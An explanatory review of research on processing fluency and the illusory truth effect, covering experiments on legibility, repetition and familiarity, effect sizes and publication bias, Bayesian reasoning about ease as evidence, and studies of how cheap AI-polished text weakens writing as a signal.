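# Processing fluency as a cue to truth, credibility and quality in human judgment

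## What processing fluency is and how researchers test it

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, reads, understands or recalls something. Disfluency is difficulty with any of these, and experimenters often create it by using faint print or a hard-to-read font. Psychologists study fluency because people tend to treat it as evidence. When the same content appears in an easy and a hard form, people often rate the easy form as truer, safer or more pleasing.

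The sentence "Osorno is in Chile" is easier to read on a white screen in strong blue than in pale yellow. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz used statements of this kind in a 1999 experiment, described in *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017). People judged the highly visible statements more likely to be true, although the colour has no bearing on where Osorno is. Schwarz (2021) points out that readers can always draw on both the information itself and the experience of processing it. Someone who knows nothing about Chilean towns may mistake the effort of reading pale letters for a sign that the claim is unfamiliar, and so perhaps doubtful.

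The idea of processing fluency grew out of research on memory. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) dates the first systematic work to the 1980s and 1990s. Memory researchers had long known that people respond faster to a word or picture when it is clearer, stays in view longer or has appeared before. They then noticed that any of these changes could also create an illusion of familiarity. The changes had little else in common but seemed to produce the same experience, and the obvious candidate for that experience was ease of processing.

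### Kinds of fluency

Perceptual fluency is how easily a participant takes in the physical form of a stimulus (whatever they see, hear or read). A crisp printout is easier to take in than a smudged photocopy of the same page.

Okuhara and colleagues use "linguistic fluency" to mean the ease of processing words, parsing grammar and pronouncing text. For example, English speakers can say "SUG" more easily than "SBG", although neither means anything, and most find "Smith" easier to pronounce than "Colquhoun".

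Conceptual fluency is how easily a person grasps meaning. A well-known passage from memory research describes how to wash clothes without naming the activity. The words are all ordinary, but readers find the passage baffling until they learn its title.

Retrieval fluency is the ease of bringing something to mind. In an experiment that Okuhara and colleagues summarise, Alexander Rothman and Norbert Schwarz asked people to recall either three of their own behaviours that raise the risk of heart disease, which most people find easy, or eight, which most find hard. Among participants with no family history of heart disease, those who recalled eight felt less vulnerable than those who recalled three, even though they had listed more reasons to worry. Presumably, the difficulty of finding examples suggested to them that there were few to find.

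How easy a text is to process depends on who is reading it. Schwarz lists several influences, including the reader's native language, colour vision, prior knowledge and lack of sleep. The kinds of fluency also overlap in practice. A statement is easier to read the second time because both its letters and its meaning are familiar. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, addressed this by repeating statements in different words. Participants might first read that "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" and later read a paraphrase with a different word order. Because the meaning was familiar but the wording was mostly new, any extra ease should have been conceptual.

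### Speed and the feeling of ease

Fluency can be objective or subjective, and the two usually occur together. In *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness*, Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002) call processing objectively fluent when it is fast or accurate. Subjective fluency is the conscious experience of ease, which they place at the edge of awareness, where people seldom attend to it.

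How fast people process information can differ from how fast or easy it feels. Winkielman and colleagues give the example of a familiar face, which a person recognises very quickly without feeling that it was easy. Reber and colleagues note anecdotally that people who have drunk alcohol may feel they are thinking much faster than they are, but they suspect that such mismatches are exceptional.

The feeling of ease also seems to combine information from different stages of processing. Reber and colleagues describe a study in which Reber and Wurtz showed people degraded shapes. Contrast with the background affected how well people detected a shape, but symmetry did not. Symmetry affected how well they told shapes apart, while contrast made only a marginal difference. Yet both influenced ratings of ease. A person who reports that something felt easy may therefore not know which stage of processing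 made it easy.

Dantlgraber, Kuhlmann and Reips (2019), in *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning*, measured performance and experience separately. They gave 403 people puzzles that involved predicting the next grid in a series. In one condition the symbols suited the rule, with figures of people moving across the grid and crosses joining up into a pattern. In the other, the researchers swapped the symbols but kept the logic. People solved an average of 2.33 of the four puzzles with the fitting symbols and 1.87 with the swapped ones. They did not work faster with the fitting symbols, and the researchers found no effect on how long people thought they had taken. Perceived time is only a stand-in for felt ease, so this is weak evidence that the feeling stayed the same. But the study is good evidence that researchers who measure only accuracy, speed or perceived time cannot assume that the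 other two change with it.

### The basic experiment and its checks

In nearly every study of fluency, researchers hold the content fixed, change something that makes it easier or harder to process, and compare people's judgments. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz, for instance, gave people the same instructions for a physical exercise in either Arial, a plain typeface, or Brush, which imitates brushwork. According to Okuhara and colleagues, readers of the Arial version expected the exercise to take less time and were more willing to make it part of their daily routine. If people are randomly assigned to a version, the typeface should be the only systematic difference between the groups.

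The alternative is to show every participant both easy and hard material, with some statements in clear print and others in faint print. Researchers usually vary which statements are in clear print from one participant to the next, so that no statement always has the advantage. Schwarz reports that this design produces stronger effects, because people are more sensitive to changes in ease than to a steady level. These larger effects may not apply outside the laboratory when, for example, someone reads a single leaflet in one font and has nothing to compare it with.

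A difference in judgment does not by itself show that ease caused it, because the change researchers made to the text may not have affected how easy it was to read. For example, people with normal vision read 18-point words about as fast as 48-point words at ordinary distances, so an experiment that compares those sizes may not vary ease of reading. Careful researchers therefore include a manipulation check, which tests whether the change had the intended effect. They time the reading or ask participants how easy the text was. Reading time indicates objective fluency and the rating indicates felt ease, so a study that uses only one check can miss a change in the other.

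Even a successful check doesn't rule out other explanations. An odd font may slow people down but also make the author look careless, which could itself lower the rating. Sanchez and Jaeger (2015), in *If it's hard to read, it changes how long you do it*, propose that reading time itself explains the effects of hard-to-read print on judgment. Ratings of ease can also be biased, because a participant who has just called a text poor may, for consistency, also call it difficult.

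One way to narrow the possibilities is to change how easily people believe they are processing a stimulus without changing the stimulus itself. Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015), in *Do I really feel it?*, attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that their skin conductance showed how easily they were processing each picture, although the device recorded nothing. Each line drawing stayed on screen for 100 to 400 milliseconds. Participants then saw a fake curve indicating either high or low ease, or no curve at all, and rated how much they liked the drawing and how easy it had been to process, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

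The false feedback affected both ratings. Average felt ease was 5.07 after the high-ease signal and 4.61 after the low-ease signal, and average liking was 3.92 and 3.72. Longer viewing also raised both ratings. Because a rising curve might simply nudge people towards higher numbers, the researchers used a falling curve to signal high ease in a second experiment. Liking was still higher after the high-ease signal, but the gap halved to about 0.10, so the nudge may well explain some of the original difference. The main analyses also include only people who believed the feedback. They therefore show that such a signal can influence liking when someone accepts it, but not how often a feeling of ease influences liking unprompted.

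### The claim that all kinds of ease work alike

Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer took the strongest available position on the kinds of fluency in a review of 2009. In a line that Vogel and colleagues quote, they concluded that "fluency exerts the same influence on judgments independently of how it is generated". Dantlgraber and colleagues set out the model behind this. Whatever makes processing easy, the resulting experience is comparable, and the person then converts it into whichever judgment the situation calls for, such as truth or liking. (They add that the model has no separate place for objective measures of performance, and that research has since moved beyond it.)

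The main evidence that different sources of fluency affect judgment in the same way is that many kinds of changes shift it in the same direction. Repetition, strong contrast, legible fonts and rhyme have all raised ratings of truth. Schwarz also treats the sources of fluency as alike in their effects, reasoning that they produce similar experiences.

If this thesis is right, an experiment with repeated trivia statements is also evidence about clean page layout, and a result about fonts also applies to plain wording. Otherwise, researchers have to establish each effect separately, and a large literature on one kind of ease offers little support for claims about another. Later experiments, including those of Vogel and colleagues, test the thesis directly.

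### Effect sizes, pooled results and replication

Forster and colleagues found a difference in liking of 0.20 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the ratings vary anyway. The standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their average, was 0.96 in one condition and 0.85 in the other, or about 0.91 combined. Dividing the difference by that figure gives an effect size:

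*d* = (3.92 − 3.72) / 0.91 ≈ 0.22

By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.5 is medium. Some researchers report *g*, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that a random rating from the high-ease condition is higher than a random rating from the low-ease condition about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For felt ease, *d* is about 0.56. The feedback shifted felt ease more than twice as much as it shifted liking, as one would expect if liking depends on much else besides ease.

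A different group of 55 participants would have produced slightly different figures. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of a study. Forster and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.009 for the difference in liking, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about 9 of 1,000 such studies if the feedback had no effect. Working back from that *p*-value gives an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35 points, which excludes zero but includes both effects too small to matter and effects nearly twice as large as the one observed.

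Since single studies are this imprecise, researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, averaging the effect sizes from many experiments on one question and usually giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Schwarz cites a meta-analysis by Weingarten and Hutchinson that covers 263 experiments on ease of retrieval alone.

An average of published results can be badly distorted, however, by publication bias, the tendency of authors and journals to publish positive findings and leave null results unpublished. Suppose the true effect is a *d* of 0.2 and many teams test it, each with 20 people per condition. At that sample size, a result is statistically significant (by the usual standard of a *p*-value below 0.05) only if the observed *d* reaches about 0.64. If journals print only the significant results in the expected direction, every published study overstates the effect at least threefold,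 and so does their average. A team would need about 390 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. To look for publication bias, analysts check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. They can also adjust the average, but the adjustments depend on guesses about what went unpublished.

A preregistered replication is a more direct remedy. Researchers repeat an earlier experiment, normally with many more participants, and publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before collecting any data. They also commit in advance to decisions that the result they want could otherwise influence, such as whom to exclude. Forster and colleagues state that they removed disbelieving participants before analysing the data, and they report the results for everyone in a supplement. With a preregistration, readers can check when researchers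 made such a decision.

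## How ease becomes a verdict, and when the inference is sound

To judge whether a sentence is true from how easy it is to read, a reader must decide what made it easy and what that cause implies about its truth. People usually do both without noticing.

### From a feeling to a judgment

A leading account of these steps is feelings-as-information theory, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983 to explain how moods affect evaluations. Under this theory, people use their feelings as they would any other information. They give a feeling more weight when it seems relevant to the question, and less when other useful information comes readily to mind (Schwarz, 2018, *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*).

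A text may be hard to follow because its arguments are incoherent, or because the reader is tired or the lighting is poor. The difficulty feels much the same in each case, and Schwarz argues that people are very sensitive to feelings of ease or difficulty but not to their source.

The reader then attributes the feeling to a cause, by default whatever he or she is judging at the time. If the real cause was faint print, this is misattribution. (A reader who notices the faint print may instead discount the feeling, which means giving it less weight.)

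Finally, the reader interprets the feeling using a naive theory, an everyday belief about what ease or difficulty indicates, and reaches a judgment. Most naive theories are correct. Familiar material, for example, is easier to process than new material. But people also apply the theory backwards and infer that something must be familiar because it is easy to process. This is a fallacy, because unfamiliar material can be easy to process too.

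Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth can still be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, compare it with guessing the sizes of cities. When researchers asked whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants, German students, who had often heard only of San Diego, did better than American students who knew both. Newspapers write more about large cities, so a familiar name is a fair but imperfect sign of size. Chernobyl, for example, is famous for other reasons.

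People have more control over how they interpret ease than over whether they feel it. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, used a statistical model that estimates how much different hidden processes contribute to people's answers. They concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people do not automatically interpret and use that ease.

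### The same ease, different verdicts

The question a person is trying to answer largely determines which naive theory comes to mind. Schwarz describes experiments in which people mistakenly thought they had seen new items before because researchers had displayed the items clearly or for a long time. When asked about the display instead, people overestimated how clear previously seen items were or how long they had stayed on screen.

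Schwarz lists five things people consider when judging whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is internally consistent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people accept it and whether the source is credible. Checking any of these properly takes work, but people can judge all five quickly by how easy the claim is to process, and ease always counts in the claim's favour. People also use ease to judge other things. They expect an exercise routine to be less demanding when the text describing it is easy to read, and they find things more beautiful when they are easy to process.

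Ease can lead people to judge a statement either true or false. In experiments by Ian Skurnik and colleagues that Reber and Unkelbach summarise, people took familiarity as a sign of truth if they believed that most familiar statements were true, and as a sign of falsehood if they believed that most were false.

Vogel and colleagues tested whether ease from familiar content and ease from strong visual contrast affect judgments in the same way. They had 264 people read trivia statements and later showed them paraphrases mixed with new statements, half in strong contrast and half in weak. One group rated how true each statement was and another rated how pretty it looked, both on a scale from 1 to 6. Familiar content raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while strong contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. Strong contrast raised the average prettiness rating from 3.44 to 4.44,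 and familiar content had no detectable effect on prettiness.

People who knew they would be rating a statement's looks might have stopped reading the words, so in a second experiment 102 participants saw each statement for five seconds and learned which rating to give only after it disappeared. Familiar content now raised truth ratings by 0.82 points and prettiness ratings by 0.16, while strong contrast raised truth ratings by 0.24 and prettiness ratings by 1.28.

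Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell the two kinds of ease apart and rely on whichever suits the question. The prettiness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because low-contrast text may be ugly however easy it is to read. If so, the contrast may have changed ease less than the paraphrases did, which would explain the truth ratings without two distinct feelings. Either way, researchers can't assume that the effect of repetition on belief predicts the size of the effect of clean print.

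### Ease that exceeds expectation

The word "table" is very easy to read, but people don't conclude from this that they saw it a minute ago. Whittlesea and Williams explored why in a 1998 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe. Participants first read real words, easily pronounced nonwords such as HENSION, and hard-to-pronounce nonwords such as STOFWUS. Later they saw old and new items of each type, pronounced each one, decided whether it was a word and said whether it had appeared earlier.

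People processed the real words fastest but made the most false recognitions with the pronounceable nonwords, which suggests that ease alone did not produce the sense of familiarity. Whittlesea and Williams called their explanation discrepancy attribution. People expect a nonsense word to be difficult, so when HENSION turns out to be easy, they look for a reason, and having seen it before is a plausible one. They don't look for a reason when a real word is easy, because they expect it to be.

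Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke extended the idea to judgments of truth in 2008. They found that contrast influenced these judgments most when a highly legible statement followed a run of less legible ones. Relative fluency is ease compared with what came before or with what a person expected. It may matter more than absolute fluency because people notice changes more readily and, according to Schwarz, consider them more informative.

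In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) failed to reproduce the effect of colour contrast on perceived truth in two online studies, one of them preregistered. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected how true the statements seemed. After combining their results with published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

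That result doesn't apply to the experiment with nonwords, which concerned memory. It also doesn't explain why repeated statements seem truer mainly when they appear among new ones. The evidence that relative fluency matters is therefore stronger for familiarity and repetition than for print.

### Whether ease works through pleasure

Easy processing is also mildly pleasant. Schwarz cites experiments in which it increased activity in the muscle people use to smile. Some researchers argue that this pleasure sways judgment, rather than people's theories about what ease indicates. In a model by Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack, unexpected ease triggers a brief positive feeling, and people base intuitive judgments on that feeling. A familiar claim would then seem true because processing it feels good.

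If that is right, spoiling the good feeling should weaken the effect of repetition on belief. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) tested this with 97 students in *Is it all about the feeling?* Between each statement and the truth judgment, they flashed a happy, sad or neutral face for 17 milliseconds, then immediately covered it with a second, neutral face so that participants could not fully make out the first. Sad faces reduced the effect of repetition when participants judged the statements a week after first seeing them, but not after ten minutes.

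In a second experiment, Stump and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that hidden images might be influencing their feelings. Repetition had less effect on this group, as the pleasure account predicts. But feelings-as-information theory also predicts this, because people who believe that hidden images may be altering their feelings have reason to distrust a feeling of ease too.

Other evidence is mixed. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) varied whether statements were positive or negative. According to Stump and colleagues, people judged the positive statements truer, but the effect of repetition did not detectably differ between the two kinds. Benjamin Hilbig repeatedly found that people were more likely to believe negatively worded claims, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between pleasure and truth. Pleasure may well contribute to the effect of ease on belief, but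 these experiments don't establish that it is the main cause.

### Training people to distrust ease

If ease always made claims more believable, experience could not teach people to treat it as a sign of falsehood. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. In the procedure, as Reber and Unkelbach describe it, participants first judged statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." For one group, every true statement appeared in strong contrast and every false one in weak contrast. The other group saw the reverse, so every statement that was easy to read was false.

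Both groups then judged obscure claims, for example about how cactuses reproduce. The first group more often accepted the claims shown in strong contrast, which is the usual pattern, while the second more often accepted those that were hard to read. In a further experiment, people who had learned from contrast that easy-to-read statements were false also became less likely to believe repeated statements, although the training had not involved repetition.

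The reversal shows that people can learn what ease indicates from a short run of examples. Unkelbach concludes more broadly that people learn the usual link between ease and truth in the same way, because true statements tend to be easier to process in everyday life. Ease would then work like the smell of milk, which people can sense directly and have learned to use to judge something harder to check.

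The experiment doesn't establish this broader claim, because people might be born with a tendency to trust ease that training can override. The reversal also doesn't show that ease is a poor guide outside the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach point out that experienced readers of murder mysteries know the obvious suspect is never guilty, but that knowledge is specific to murder mysteries.

Training that reverses the usual link between fluency and truth also transfers less widely than it first appeared to. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, trained people with contrast and then varied contrast and repetition together. Participants now distrusted strong contrast but, as Vogel and colleagues report, still took repetition as a sign of truth. The link was also harder to reverse when the training itself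 used repetition. This may be because people have long experience of hearing true things repeated, but much less of seeing them in strong contrast.

### When ease is good evidence

Reber and Unkelbach ask whether people are justified in trusting ease. They adopt a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and they count a process as reliable if it does better than chance. To apply this they use Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability:

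P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Here P(true | easy) is the probability that a statement is true given that it feels easy. P(true) is the base rate, the share of all statements that are true. P(easy | true) is the share of true statements that feel easy, and P(easy | false) is the share of false statements that feel easy.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the statements someone meets are true, and that 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones feel easy. Out of 100 statements, 60 are true and 42 of those feel easy. Another 40 are false, and 16 of those feel easy. That makes 58 easy statements, of which 42 are true:

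P(true | easy) = (0.70 × 0.60) / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.42 / 0.58 ≈ 0.72

Ease raises the probability that a statement is true from 60% to about 72%. Difficulty lowers it to 43%, since only 18 of the 42 hard statements are true. A person who accepts every easy statement and rejects every hard one will be right 66 times out of 100, compared with 60 for someone who accepts everything.

Suppose that 60 of 100 statements are true, and that 95% of both the true and the false ones feel easy. Then 57 true statements and 38 false ones feel easy, so 60% of the easy statements are true, the same as the base rate. A person who accepts the easy statements and rejects the hard ones will be right 59 times, while someone who ignores ease and accepts everything will be right 60 times.

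Ease is therefore evidence only if true statements feel easy more often than false ones. Surprisingly, the simple case that Reber and Unkelbach analyse doesn't meet this condition. They consider only statements a person has met before and assume that exposure makes true and false ones equally easy. The formula then reduces to the base rate, so trusting easy statements is reliable as long as most of the statements people meet are true. In that case the base rate does all the work. (They suspect that false statements may in fact be less easy, because they fit less well with what people know, but had no evidence of it.)

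Ease can be more useful for distinguishing statements a person has encountered from those they have not. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so people should encounter the correct one more often than any particular mistake. One reviewer of the paper worked through an example that included all possible statements. If one in 1,000 statements is true, and a third of the true ones but only one in 1,000 of the false ones feel easy, then a statement that feels easy has about a 25% chance of being true. That is 250 times the base rate, but the statement is still probably false.

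Reber and Unkelbach concede that nobody has measured what share of the statements people encounter are true. They expect the share to be high because speakers generally say what they believe. They also cite a comparison of cancer information in Wikipedia and a professional database, which found errors in less than 2% of cases in each. Advertising and political campaigns are exceptions, since they can repeat a false claim until it feels familiar. Authoritarian governments can also keep true claims from becoming familiar by suppressing them.

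### What happens when polish is cheap

Good prose used to take skill and time, so its quality revealed something about the writer. Economists call this a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, a signal is informative when people who lack some quality do not find it worthwhile to imitate those who have it. Language models can produce polished text in seconds, whether or not it is accurate. This could push P(easy | false) up towards P(easy | true), as in the example where 95% of both true and false statements feel easy.

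In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how the value of written proposals as a signal changed on Freelancer.com. Employers on the site post one-off jobs, and freelancers apply with a short proposal and an asking price. They examined about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from 2021 to 2024 and used a language model to score a large share of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the freelancer had tailored the text to the job.

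Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. From late March 2024, the same difference was worth $14.85, a fall of 42%. Proposals that freelancers generated with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. High scores had also stopped predicting which freelancers would complete the job with a five-star rating.

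Before ChatGPT, employers in the study valued tailoring, which showed that an applicant had spent time on their particular job. Clear English, a professional tone and generic statements about skills and experience had no significant effect on what they would pay, even then. The study supports the general argument about costly signals, but the signal that lost its value was effort rather than ease of reading.

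Galdin and Silbert also estimate that, without written signals, employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation in which proposals convey no information, not from changes observed on the site.

The employers do seem to have adjusted. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on the score went with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired, but after the site introduced its AI tool, the figure fell to about 10%. Employers, like Unkelbach's participants, had some opportunity to learn because they could see how their hires turned out. But someone who reads an AI-written explanation of an unfamiliar subject may never find out whether it was correct.

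In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can tell true text from false. They prepared true and false summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The false ones matched the true ones in length and tone but contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty". Each of 81 participants rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had support.

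Without a label, false summaries averaged 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.43). With the panel, false summaries averaged 3.93 and true ones 8.08. But the researchers set the panel by hand to always be correct, so it practically gave readers the answer. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result without a label as a "fluency trap", in which people trust false text because it reads well.

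That result leaves open whether readers can tell true from false. Each person rated only one unlabelled summary. If the groups were of equal size, about 27 people rated a true one and 54 a false one. Working back from the *p*-value gives a 95% confidence interval in which true summaries score between about 1.7 points lower and 0.7 points higher than false ones, so the data are compatible with a modest ability to spot the truth. With groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the real gap was at least about 1.6 points.

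The topics also differed, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Without a label, every true summary was about quantum computing and every false one was about silk or matcha. Under the "Made with AI" banner, the true summaries were about silk or matcha and the false ones were about quantum computing, and the true summaries scored higher (6.70 against 5.04). The quantum computing summaries got the lower ratings in both conditions, whether they were true or false.

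If topic and truth each shift ratings by a fixed amount, and the banner changes neither shift, the four averages imply that people rated summaries about silk and matcha 1.08 points higher than those about quantum computing, and true summaries 0.58 points higher than false ones. The 0.58-point estimate is too imprecise to show that readers could tell true summaries from false ones, but it does show that a difference between topics could easily have hidden that ability.

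The experiment also can't show that polish misled anyone, because every summary was polished. Readers may have accepted the Hua Dynasty simply because they knew little about Chinese history. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed clumsily written versions of the same summaries.

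## Repeated statements and judged truth

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, the many studies of repetition are also evidence about how ease affects belief. Their findings may apply less well to other sources of ease if repetition also affects belief in other ways.

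### The standard experiment

Most experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a list of statements, often while doing a small task such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. Researchers choose claims that few people can check from memory, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". The effect of repetition is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements.

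Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first showed that repetition makes statements seem truer, in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions held two weeks apart, college students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, with increases for both true and false statements. Ratings of the unrepeated statements did not change, so the students had not simply become more willing to rate any statement as true over the month.

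### How large the effect is

Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke published the first meta-analysis in 2010, covering 51 studies. The effect size was 0.39 when researchers compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, included 182 studies with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. After correcting for inflated results from small studies, they estimated a *g* of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). That would be about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale that Hassan and Barber (2021) used in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, where people's average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of about 0.66.

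The correction was necessary because published studies seem to find the effect too often. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued 181 studies from 93 articles. Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test of the effect, 124 (96%) found it. Henderson and colleagues consider that rate suspicious because psychology experiments on average probably have less than a 50% chance of detecting a real effect.

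That comparison may be too harsh. In most of these experiments each person rates both repeated and new statements, which makes the test more sensitive than a comparison of separate groups. Hassan and Barber calculated that 40 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.53 in such an experiment, and the laboratory and classroom studies that Henderson and colleagues found averaged 89 participants. But some studies had as few as 12, and if the true effect is nearer 0.37, a success rate of 96% is hard to explain without some selection.

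Ye and colleagues found more direct evidence of bias by plotting each effect size against its precision. Without bias, imprecise results should scatter evenly around the average. Instead, most were positive and significant, and few similarly imprecise studies found no effect. To correct for this, the researchers modelled how effect size changes with imprecision and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. The most precise results clustered near this corrected estimate, below the uncorrected average. The method is less accurate when studies differ greatly, as these do.

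Missing data also make the size of the effect harder to estimate. Henderson and colleagues abandoned a planned meta-analysis after a trial with some of the papers from the 2010 meta-analysis, which did not report enough to estimate the effect without questionable assumptions. In the map they made instead, 49% of the studies gave no usable information about how much ratings varied, which is normally needed to calculate an effect size. Dechêne and colleagues had filled such gaps with an estimate from the studies that did report it. Henderson and colleagues object that those studies may have been more careful and had less variable ratings, in which case the estimate would exaggerate the effect. Ye and colleagues had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, but their overall estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when they tried the lowest and highest values seen in other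 studies. The effect almost certainly exists, and its average size in experiments of this kind is probably near 0.4.

The true effect appears to vary widely around its average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 between comparisons, based on the variances that Ye and colleagues report. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of them are below zero. Part of the variation comes from experiments that marked statements as false or had people judge their truth at first exposure, both of which weakened the effect.

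The effect also depends on the kind of statement. It was 0.41 for standard statements, mostly trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers had not always chosen headlines whose truth was unclear, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it rests on 43 effect sizes for headlines and 309 for standard statements. Even so, applying the 0.41 figure to news would probably overestimate the effect.

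Repetition seems to make people more willing to believe a claim whether or not it is true. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the gap was not significant after Ye and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies.

### What researchers have mostly tested

Three quarters of the studies in the map by Henderson and colleagues used trivia, and more than half tested students. Every first author worked in one of 12 Western countries. In 85% of the studies, participants saw each statement only once before the test. The wording at test was identical in 82%, and only 4% used paraphrases. Outside the laboratory, people may hear a rumour many times, in different words and from different people.

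The methods varied far more than the materials. Henderson and colleagues counted 55 different tasks or combinations of tasks in the exposure phase and 19 ways of measuring judged truth. This variety gives researchers many chances to see the data first and then choose the analysis that gives the result they want. Preregistration would limit this, but only 15 of the 93 articles included a preregistered study. Only three repeated an experiment from another article. Somewhat reassuringly, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the 43 studies they judged to be at low risk of bias and the other 139.

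### What further repetitions add

Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
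| Second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

A single earlier showing produced about half of the total gain in each experiment. Hassan and Barber conclude that belief rises logarithmically, so that each repetition adds less than the one before but always adds something. A logarithmic curve fit their data better than a straight line, but they did not compare it with a curve that levels off. They found no significant differences among 9, 18 and 27 showings, so a plateau after about nine would also fit the data.

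All the statements were true, so participants didn't leave with false beliefs, but the experiments can't show whether falsehoods follow the same curve. The repetitions also had no apparent purpose. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback that Hassan and Barber describe, a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition had one effect that made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, so they trusted him less.

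### Whether knowledge protects people

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer whether or not people knew the answer. Some of the statements contradicted common knowledge, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Early researchers had assumed that repetition works only when people don't know the answer.

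They then compared two models of how people reach an answer. Each is a branching tree in which a person may retrieve the relevant knowledge (with probability K), rely on how easy the statement is to process and answer "true" (with probability F), or guess "true" (with probability G). Repetition increases F. The models differ in which step comes first.

In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and answer correctly if they find the relevant fact. They turn to ease only if the search fails, and they guess if ease gives them no answer either. The probability that someone calls a false statement true is then:

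P("true" | false statement) = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

In the fluency-first model, a person who relies on ease answers "true" without consulting memory. Knowledge matters only when ease has not already settled the question:

P("true" | false statement) = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that people can retrieve the fact that refutes a statement 90% of the time, that they answer "true" half the time when guessing, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. Acceptance of the falsehood then rises from 5.5% to 6% under the knowledge-first model, and from 14.5% to 24% under the fluency-first model. For true statements, the two models make the same predictions, because knowledge and ease both lead to the answer "true", whichever comes first. Only falsehoods that people firmly know to be false can clearly distinguish the models.

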